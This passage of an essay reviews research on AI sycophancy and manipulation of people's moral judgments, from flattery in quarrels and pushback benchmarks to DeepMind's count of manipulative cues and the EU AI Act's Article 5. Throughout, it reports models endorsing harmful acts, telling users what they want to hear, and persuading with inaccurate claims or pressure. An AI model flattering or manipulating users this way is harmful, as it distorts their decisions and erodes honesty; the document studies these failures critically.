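Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing. They used three collections of text:

- **General requests for advice (3,027).** Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher.
- **Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (2,000).** People describe a quarrel there and other members decide who was at fault. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had blamed, and the models sided with the author in 51% of them.
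- **Statements about potentially harmful acts (6,560).** One person was thinking of putting a former supervisor's signature on some work and submitting it. The models endorsed 47% of such acts.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

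The percentages for the advice requests and the harmful acts leave out every reply that took no explicit stand. For the advice requests, only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies remained, so the figures describe what models do when they give a verdict, which they often avoid. People's endorsement rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. The forum's members can also be wrong, though the result held up when the researchers used judgments from paid online workers instead.

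### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had behaved like a Reddit poster whom the forum had blamed, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average rating after flattery minus the average rating after criticism.

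| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery.

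Participants rated flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

Participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", which means many of them can't have thought they were getting the kind of reassurance people get on the way to a party. The effects were also stronger among those who thought their adviser more objective, as we would expect if flattery works partly by making people believe that somebody neutral has checked their view. That is the kind of mistake the trickery account requires. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and on Noggle's account leaving out something relevant can be a fault too.

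The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral condition. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The results therefore show the gap between approval and condemnation, and we can't tell how much of it comes from the approval. A neutral reply may be hard to write, since the researchers found that replies meant to be neutral often came across as mild approval.

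### Newer models and real conversations

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that largely avoids deciding who is right. They gave models 1,000 conflicts, each told once by each party, and asked for a one-word verdict. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out. A model that clears both is probably telling at least one of them what they want to hear.

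In the apps that the public uses, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both parties in 21% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. Through the developer interfaces, the rates were 11% for Gemini, 22% for Claude, 82% for DeepSeek and 20% for ChatGPT. Most research on sycophancy uses the developer interfaces, so its results may not match what ordinary users get. The test is limited because each party tells the story sympathetically, and a careful human who heard only one version at a time might also clear both. The models also had to answer in one word, so they could not say that it depends.

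Real users can argue back, which makes flattery and undue agreement more likely. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight recent models for agreement over five messages. The models gave in, flattered or otherwise failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, with GPT-6-Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the grading model cited, 94% came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them. These rates don't measure how often models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed.

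Anthropic found much lower rates in about 38,000 real requests for guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that imitated this pushback. In a test built from real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. The company doesn't credit the training with the whole improvement, because so much else had changed between the two models. Another Claude model did the grading.

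Some users systematically leave moral judgments to an AI model. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and classed between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 as severe cases of this. Across nearly 8,000 moderate and severe cases, almost all the users asked for verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they seldom disputed the answers. Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story.

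In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, these cases got more thumbs-up than average, so training on such ratings would encourage them. The researchers found nobody who clearly came to regret a moral judgment taken from Claude. But they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and someone who has wrongly decided that her partner is a narcissist may never learn that she was wrong.

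Users' complaints won't reveal much flattery either. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with a scripted chatbot, participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them, the highest rate for any of the five tactics.

### When reassurance is warranted

A model can still be generous with kindness. Someone who is afraid of being a bad person may read every consideration as a judgment on herself. If a model tells the nurse that plenty of decent people would find this decision hard, she may stop defending herself and think about what her friend did. The statement is true whichever way she decides, and it doesn't favour either course.

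Reassurance that depends on the facts engages the wish for approval without exploiting it. Pulipaka and colleagues score a model's kindness separately from its judgment for a similar reason. In their example, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects that it was deliberate. A model can acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't show intent. Their grading model rates how serious a piece of flattery is by what would change if it were deleted. The failure is minor if the recommendation would stay the same, but more serious if the main message would change, because the flattery was then used in place of an argument.

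Repeated reassurance is harder to judge. If the nurse asks a third time whether she is a bad person, another reassuring answer would be as true as the first, but she may be starting to depend on reassurance. Asking what is still bothering her might bring out a worry that the first two answers didn't address.

### When a model withholds approval

Making models less flattering can make them cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the models also more often ignored or dismissed what users had said about their feelings, and Gemini's rate of doing so rose from 5.5% to 42%. Instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making any of them colder. This suggests that models can be honest without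 being cold, though the researchers had tuned these instructions on their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

On both the trickery and vulnerability accounts, a model that is cold by accident isn't manipulating anyone. It would be different if the model were warm whenever the nurse leaned towards reporting and curt whenever she considered keeping quiet. Skinner's students supposedly used much the same method to move him into the hallway. Every sentence the model wrote could be true, and she would still be learning that she has to agree to be treated kindly. On the vulnerability account, this is manipulation for the same reason that flattery is. It may be harder to notice than flattery, because she might blame the curt replies on her own bad behaviour.

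A model can still express honest disapproval. It can tell the nurse that it thinks silence would be wrong because patients may be hurt, and she can dispute that. But it shouldn't make its help or friendliness depend on whether she gives in. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, a model fails if it insists on a course that the user has declined, or makes further help conditional on that course. They found at most three failures to respect users' choices in each run, so current models don't seem to do this much unless told to.

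The danger is easy to overlook, as with the critical model in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. The model followed instructions to condemn people's behaviour in real conflicts where nobody had established who was at fault. Those people came away more willing to apologise than the people whom the other model had flattered. Some of the people it condemned may have had nothing to apologise for, although the result looks good because apologies often mend quarrels.

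### Praising the nurse

In reply 5, the model praises the nurse and endorses whatever she is leaning towards. Suppose first that she is leaning towards silence and that the false record has put patients at risk. The model tells her that she is a loyal friend and that her instinct to protect her colleague is right. The praise may be accurate, since she probably is loyal, but it makes her more confident in a bad decision and draws her attention away from the patients. It can count as manipulation on the trickery account if the model intends that effect, and it does count as manipulation on the vulnerability account if the model relies on how much she wants to hear it.

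Suppose that she is leaning towards reporting and ought to report. The model tells her that she has more integrity than most nurses and that she is right. Its conclusion is true, and on Tarsney's definition the model hasn't manipulated her, because it has encouraged the choice that she would endorse with more information and time. But if the model would have praised her loyalty just as warmly had she leaned the other way, her confidence has still risen from 60% to 86% for no reason, and is closer to the truth only by luck. The remark about her integrity is also baseless, since the model's only information about her comes from a few messages sent at 1 a.m.

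The luck matters in practice. A nurse who has heard that she is right has little reason to ask exactly what her friend changed, or whether there is an innocent explanation. When her manager asks why she is making the report, she will have no better grounds than she had before. If approval made her confident, she may also back down as soon as her friend calls in tears.

The same words can be honest. If the model has weighed what she told it, and would have said that she ought to report even if she had hoped to hear otherwise, its endorsement is advice that she happens to like. The advice would be better if the model gave its reasons and said what would change its conclusion, because she could then check it.

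She can't tell from one pleasant reply which kind of endorsement she has received. Her friend could open the same app that night, describe a hectic shift and a form she filled in to save time, and ask whether she did anything wrong. If the app behaved like the ones Klem and Peters tested, there is a fair chance it would tell the friend that she did nothing wrong either.

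## Experiments on how models change people's judgments

Several experiments show that language models can change people's moral judgments, but few can show how. If a model persuades a nurse to report her friend, she may have noticed a good reason she had previously missed, or she may have been too tired to spot the flaw in a bad one. She would give the same answer on a questionnaire either way.

### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided chatbot

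For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against killing. The other argued as a utilitarian, for whatever would do the most good overall. The experiment had 124 participants, who judged 20 moral dilemmas three times:

1. They first answered on their own.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again.
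3. Two weeks after that, they answered on their own once more.

Someone who approves of harming one person to save several may care a lot about the outcome or care little about the rule. To separate these, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm produces the better outcome, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worth it, so both count against it. Let *a* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when rules and outcomes agree, and *c* the share she rejects when they conflict. Her utilitarian score *U* and her rule-based score *D* are

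*U* = *a* − *c* and *D* = *c* / (1 − *U*).

If a participant rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when rules and outcomes agree and five out of ten when they conflict, *U* is 0.4 and *D* is about 0.83.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

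Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized the chatbots' arguments. Psychologists contrast internalization with compliance, in which people give the answer that seems expected and privately keep their own view. The follow-up is good evidence against compliance, because two weeks later there was no chatbot to agree with. But people can sincerely adopt a view without being moved by good reasons. Othello's jealousy was sincere and lasted until he had killed Desdemona, and a fear acquired by conditioning can last for years. Someone can also follow a sound argument and forget it within a week. We can therefore infer little about what caused a change from how long it lasts. Participants also saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their last answers.

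The researchers had suggested that people might be open to a chatbot's moral arguments because they think it has no agenda. These chatbots had one, because each was instructed to argue from a single moral theory. Anyone who thought they were neutral had a false belief, which would matter on the trickery account. The experiment can't distinguish people who weighed the arguments from people who trusted the chatbots because they seemed impartial, and no group received the same verdicts without the arguments.

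In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone, then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on *D* than people who had worked alone. The researchers estimated that this increase made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by between 0.22 and 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot raised *U* by 0.67 standard deviations, but this had no significant effect on people's views of any policy.

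The policy results could reflect a principle that people understood and applied to new cases, but few moral principles count against all of the policies, which included free choice on abortion, stricter gun laws, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues had predicted a general reluctance to endorse new policies, based on people's preference for the status quo and on omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. On their explanation, the chatbot may have changed policy views partly by strengthening a bias. Some philosophers would reply that doing harm really is worse than allowing it, in which case people were responding to a reason.

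### Counterarguments for younger and older adults

In Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues' *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. After answering, participants watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their view, read the argument aloud and answered again. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

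| | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Older and younger adults did not differ significantly in how often they reversed their judgments, though older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch version. In the footbridge version, older adults who reversed their judgment had scored lower than other older adults on nine of ten cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues found no such pattern among younger adults or in the switch version.

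We would expect this if the argument worked because some people found it hard to answer, which would point to a weakness on their part. However, people who had found the question difficult were also more likely to reverse their judgment in both versions, and people who had felt unsure were more likely to do so in the switch version. Someone who is unsure has good reason to give a new argument more weight. The researchers accept that they can't tell a sensible change of mind from undue persuasion with this design.

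The experiments also had no group that heard a counterargument from a human, so the reversals may have little to do with AI. A group that just answered twice would also have helped, because the experimenter reminded participants of their answer before showing them the case against it, and some people may change an answer only because someone seems to question it. On the six-point scale, a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. For the vulnerability account, the most useful missing comparison is a bad argument. If people with lower test scores had reversed just as often after reading one, it would be much clearer that their difficulty in judging arguments explained the result.

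### The same advice without its argument

An earlier experiment did test whether an argument made any difference. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma, with or without its argument. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gives the results for the 1,269 people who correctly identified the adviser and the advice. The table shows how many thought it right to push the man.

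| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in favour of pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, in favour of pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but the researchers detected no additional effect from including an argument. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. The nurse's wish to stop deciding and go to sleep is similar.

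ChatGPT's advice does badly on the test of whether an influence would work equally well for a false conclusion. When ChatGPT gave no argument, 77% of participants agreed with advice in favour of pushing and 77% agreed with advice against it. If the question has a right answer, people accepted the wrong advice as readily as the right advice. Unlike honest testimony, ChatGPT's advice also did not depend on the facts, since it had given both answers to questions that differed only in wording.

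The experiment doesn't show that arguments never matter, because the main considerations in the footbridge case are obvious and participants may have supplied the missing argument themselves. An argument might add much more in a case like the nurse's, where she may not know how dangerous an unchecked pump is. The experiment also used advice from December 2022, and ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the footbridge dilemma.

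### A decision about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision that, unlike a trolley problem, could cost participants money. Participants had a chance to win £97 and were asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants found ChatGPT far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody.

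Nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade participants, and it affirmed what they meant to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount to a participant, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' average. An adviser who endorses everyone's plan can stop individuals from reconsidering without changing the average donation, so an unchanged average doesn't show that the advice had no influence.

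Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also thought it less manipulative. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of manipulation, because on both the trickery and vulnerability accounts an adviser can manipulate people by agreeing with them.

### Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards that favoured one side or talked to the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues in the steered condition, and not to deceive people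 or invent information in the unsteered condition.

The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- disparaging or scapegoating a group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the information around them

An invented deadline in reply 3 would count as false urgency, and it would be an appeal to guilt to tell the nurse that a good person wouldn't hesitate. In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when steered and 8.8% when unsteered.

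The extra cues made little difference to people's opinions about policy. The table shows what share of the participants who started on the opposite side ended up on the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Steered model | Unsteered model | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The steered model did significantly better than the unsteered one only for health supplements. Cues might explain that difference, but Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

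When the researchers analysed each cue separately, they found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged a group or made them doubt the information around them. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because a person was already resisting, in which case those appeals didn't cause the failure to persuade. Even if appeals to guilt do tend to backfire, reply 4 can still be a clumsy attempt at manipulation.

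The unsteered model may have persuaded people by trickery rather than with reasons, because it still had a hidden goal, argued for one side, and could mislead people by leaving things out, which isn't one of the eight cues. On policy, participants gave it an average of 3.70 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective. Many of them apparently misjudged what kind of adviser they had, which matters on the trickery account even if every statement was true.

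The count can also include replies that aren't manipulative. The definition of an appeal to guilt covers making someone feel that it would be wrong not to act, even if it wouldn't be. Telling the nurse that she would share responsibility for an injury could therefore count as a cue even if the guilt it caused was warranted. The model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but 57% of the time on difficult ones.

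### Benchmarks with simulated users

Testing models on thousands of people is expensive, so most benchmarks of manipulative behaviour use a second model to play the user. In the 13,000 simulated conversations that Yue and colleagues collected, total manipulation scores correlated at −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance. Invented facts and false claims of authority were rare, but each additional point on those scales was associated with a larger drop in resistance than a point on the emotional blackmail scale.

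This link between tactics and success is much tighter than the one Akbulut and colleagues found in people. One explanation is that GPT-4o played the user and another version of GPT-4o judged the conversations. A judge model that detects manipulation may treat its presence as evidence that it worked. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When the DeepMind researchers replaced people with simulated users, the share of replies containing a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% in the steered condition and from 8.8% to 22.3% in the unsteered one.

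These benchmarks are better evidence of what models write than of what influences people. Yue and colleagues also had each model write out private reasoning, which their judge could read. This reasoning is some, though weak, evidence of why a model chose its words, which is the question that matters on Klenk's account.

### Facts, accuracy and personalization

Studies of political persuasion suggest that models persuade mostly by giving people information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations. The prompts and training methods that made models most persuasive also tended to increase the number of these claims. In 2025 experiments summarized by Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland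 by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

This would be rational persuasion if the claims were true and people weighed them, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, more of them from models that supported right-wing candidates. A voter convinced by a false statistic ends up with a false belief even though she is trying to follow the evidence. On the trickery account, whether the model manipulated her depends on whether it intended her to believe something false, and counting or fact-checking its claims can't establish that.

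A large number of claims can also persuade people who don't assess them. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory described in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), attentive people respond to the quality of arguments, while distracted or unmotivated people respond more to how many there are. Twenty facts about pump failures might inform the nurse if she reads them on a free afternoon, but at 1 a.m. she might give in just because there are so many.

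*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) gives another reason not to equate persuasiveness with good reasoning. It ranked 22 human and AI debaters in two ways. The nine AI debaters took the top nine places when people chose which side they found more persuasive, but several of the AI debaters fell and the human debaters did much better when an automated system scored the logic of the debates.

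Results on personalization are mixed. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages adapted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains. Hackenburg's team tested a different kind of personalization, giving models a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some tests details such as age and party. These details would not reveal that someone was exhausted after a double shift, so the small gains don't show that this information would add little to a model's persuasiveness.

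### Naming the tactics as they happen

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how an influence worked. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. About half of them saw on-screen labels identifying the chatbot's tactics and the hidden aims those tactics might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of the other participants.

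Much of the chatbot's influence thus seems to have depended on people not knowing what it was doing. But no group saw similar labels on an honest adviser's replies, and telling people that a chatbot may be manipulating them could lead them to discount its good arguments along with its bad ones. The labels were also better than a real service could easily provide, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a separate model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human readers.

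### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better experiment would vary both the quality of the argument and the state of the reader. Researchers could recruit nurses, give them a case about a colleague who falsified safety checks, and randomly assign each nurse to be tested after a night shift or after two days off. Half of each group would read a sound argument, and the other half would read an unsound argument for the same conclusion.

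The two arguments would need the same length, tone and number of claims. The sound one might rest on how often unchecked pumps give the wrong dose. The unsound one might describe a single death as if such deaths were common, even though the case file gives the true rate. Before the experiment, the researchers should check that rested readers with plenty of time can find the flaw. Some versions should argue for reporting the colleague and others for keeping quiet, so that the results don't depend on which choice is right.

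Some rested and some tired nurses should read no argument, because tiredness alone may change moral judgments. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reviews experiments on a related condition, time pressure, which made people less utilitarian in some studies, more utilitarian in others and no different in a few. In still others, the effect depended on details of the dilemma, such as whether killing one person would save five or 500. Another group of nurses could read only the verdict, as in Krügel's experiment.

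The table shows some possible results, using invented figures for the share of nurses who switch to the argument's conclusion.

| Possible result | Rested, sound | Rested, unsound | Tired, sound | Tired, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness makes no difference | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Tired people miss good reasons | 30% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Tired people accept bad reasons | 30% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
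| Quality hardly matters to anyone | 30% | 28% | 30% | 28% |

If tired nurses accepted bad reasons, an adviser who saved weak arguments for the end of a shift would exploit a vulnerability. If tiredness only made nurses miss good reasons, an honest adviser would do better to wait until morning, but a dishonest one would gain nothing from the timing. With the figures above, researchers would need about 170 nurses in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that tired nurses accept bad reasons.

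This would still not separate the trickery account from the vulnerability account, because an unsound argument that persuades someone also leads her into a mistake. To separate them, a chatbot would have to pressure some of the nurses with the version of reply 3 in which everything is true. The researchers would then ask each nurse who gave in whether she knew she could wait and whether she thought sending the report now was best. They could ask her again after she had slept.

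If nearly all the tired nurses who gave in said they had thought it better to wait, that would support Noggle's view that pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. If many of those who gave in had made no mistake, but tired nurses gave in far more often than rested ones, the pressure would count as manipulation on the vulnerability account but not on the trickery account. These results wouldn't settle which verdict is right, but they would show how often the two accounts give different verdicts in practice.

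These experiments use fixed texts, so they could show what works on tired people but not whether a model would do it. To test that, researchers could have a model write its own arguments for an assigned conclusion and tell it, in half the conversations, that the user has just finished a double shift. Independent readers who didn't know which conversations those were would then judge the arguments. If the model's arguments were weaker or more repetitive in those conversations, that would be evidence that it was making use of the user's tiredness, even if she never changed her mind.

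## How law and developers' rules draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules about manipulation while philosophers still disagree about what it is. The most directly relevant law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose first two prohibitions cover AI uses that manipulate people or exploit the vulnerable. Both began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

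### Techniques that the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, "purposefully manipulative" techniques and deceptive techniques. Using one of them isn't enough to break the law, because four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses at least one of the listed techniques.
3. The technique is meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
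4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The first draft covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how amendments from the European Parliament added the others. The draft reflected the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. It would hardly have applied to moral advice, since the nurse can read every word the model writes.

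The Act doesn't define any of these techniques, so companies have to rely on the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

The ban on deceptive techniques follows the trickery account. The Commission takes it to cover false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people, or does deceive them, and that undermines their free choice. A true statement might also count, because the Court has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The ban could therefore cover the picture of the young mother who died, if the model left out how rare such deaths are. Ordinary factual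 errors by a chatbot generally don't count, especially if the company has warned users about them and added safeguards.

The ban on manipulative techniques is closer to the vulnerability account. According to the guidelines, such techniques typically exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors". The Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert, but it also applies the ban to influence that people notice and still can't resist. A model therefore couldn't avoid the ban merely by telling the nurse that it was pressing her because she was tired.

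The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to undermine free choice, whether or not any human intended this. A system may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation earns approval in training. For learning from training data, the guidelines cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that trained a chatbot on users' ratings, and never checked how the chatbot earned them, would have trouble claiming this exemption.

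The guidelines are least convincing on the difference between manipulation and lawful persuasion. They sensibly allow persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason, if it gives people accurate information and lets them evaluate it. But they also describe persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This description fits advertising better than honest moral advice, which often asks people to act against their own interests. A nurse who reports a friend, for example, may gain nothing and lose the friendship.

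### Whether tiredness, insecurity and loneliness count

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act reflects the vulnerability account. It prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", but only where this materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law presumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

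The Commission reads "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include cognitive and emotional ones, but each must come from one of the listed grounds. Most of these grounds are lasting (disability, for example, means a long-term impairment), but a temporary social or economic situation, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can also qualify. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone may experience it, though the Commission adds that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines don't discuss chatbot users who are tired or insecure, but the table applies the same reasoning to those states.

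| State | Article 5(1)(a), manipulative techniques | Article 5(1)(b), listed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Can count, as a situational factor | Doesn't count by itself |
| Insecurity | Can count, as a psychological vulnerability | Counts only if it is due to a listed ground, such as being a teenager or having a long-term anxiety disorder |
| Loneliness | Can count | Doesn't count by itself |

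So the nurse gets less protection for her exhaustion than a 15-year-old gets for inexperience. A practical reason is that a regulator can establish someone's age much more easily than how tired she was on a particular night. But a chatbot can tell from the nurse's messages that she is exhausted, while it may learn nothing from them about her age, income or health.

Detecting tiredness doesn't by itself break either rule. The Commission gives the example of a system that detects when drivers are drowsy and alerts them to rest, and calls it beneficial. A model that suggests the nurse sleep on her decision is doing something similar. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a company that secretly infers consumers' emotions so that it can offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. This is close to what Wynn-Williams accused Facebook of letting advertisers do.

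### The requirement of significant harm

Both prohibitions require significant harm, whereas neither the trickery account nor the vulnerability account requires manipulation to cause any harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking would therefore not break the law, even if it caused some discomfort. A chatbot that manipulated a woman into staying away from an abusive partner would not break it either.

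This requirement excludes much of what can go wrong with moral advice. If a model wears the nurse down until she makes a sensible decision, she has grounds to complain about how she reached it, but she has no injury or financial loss and probably no lasting distress. The law does not count making an important decision for bad reasons as a harm in itself.

Harm to other people raises a different problem. If the nurse reports her friend, the friend may lose her job, which is normally a serious economic harm. Suppose the friend did falsify the record and deserved to be dismissed. If regulators still count the dismissal as harm, a model is more likely to break the law by encouraging justified reports than by encouraging people to let small matters drop. If they don't count it, they have to decide whether she deserved it, and so judge the moral question that the vulnerability account had let them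 avoid.

There is still a good case for some threshold. Without one, a regulator could investigate any chatbot for sounding slightly pushy. The Commission says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Because it also considers how many people are affected, there could also be a case against a chatbot that does a little damage to each of many users, though the harm to individuals must still be significant.

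### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had additional powers to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

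*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, so manipulation has not been the first priority. There seems to have been no public case about manipulative advice by early December 2026, so nobody knows how a court would interpret "appreciably impair" or "significant harm" in a conversation about ethics.

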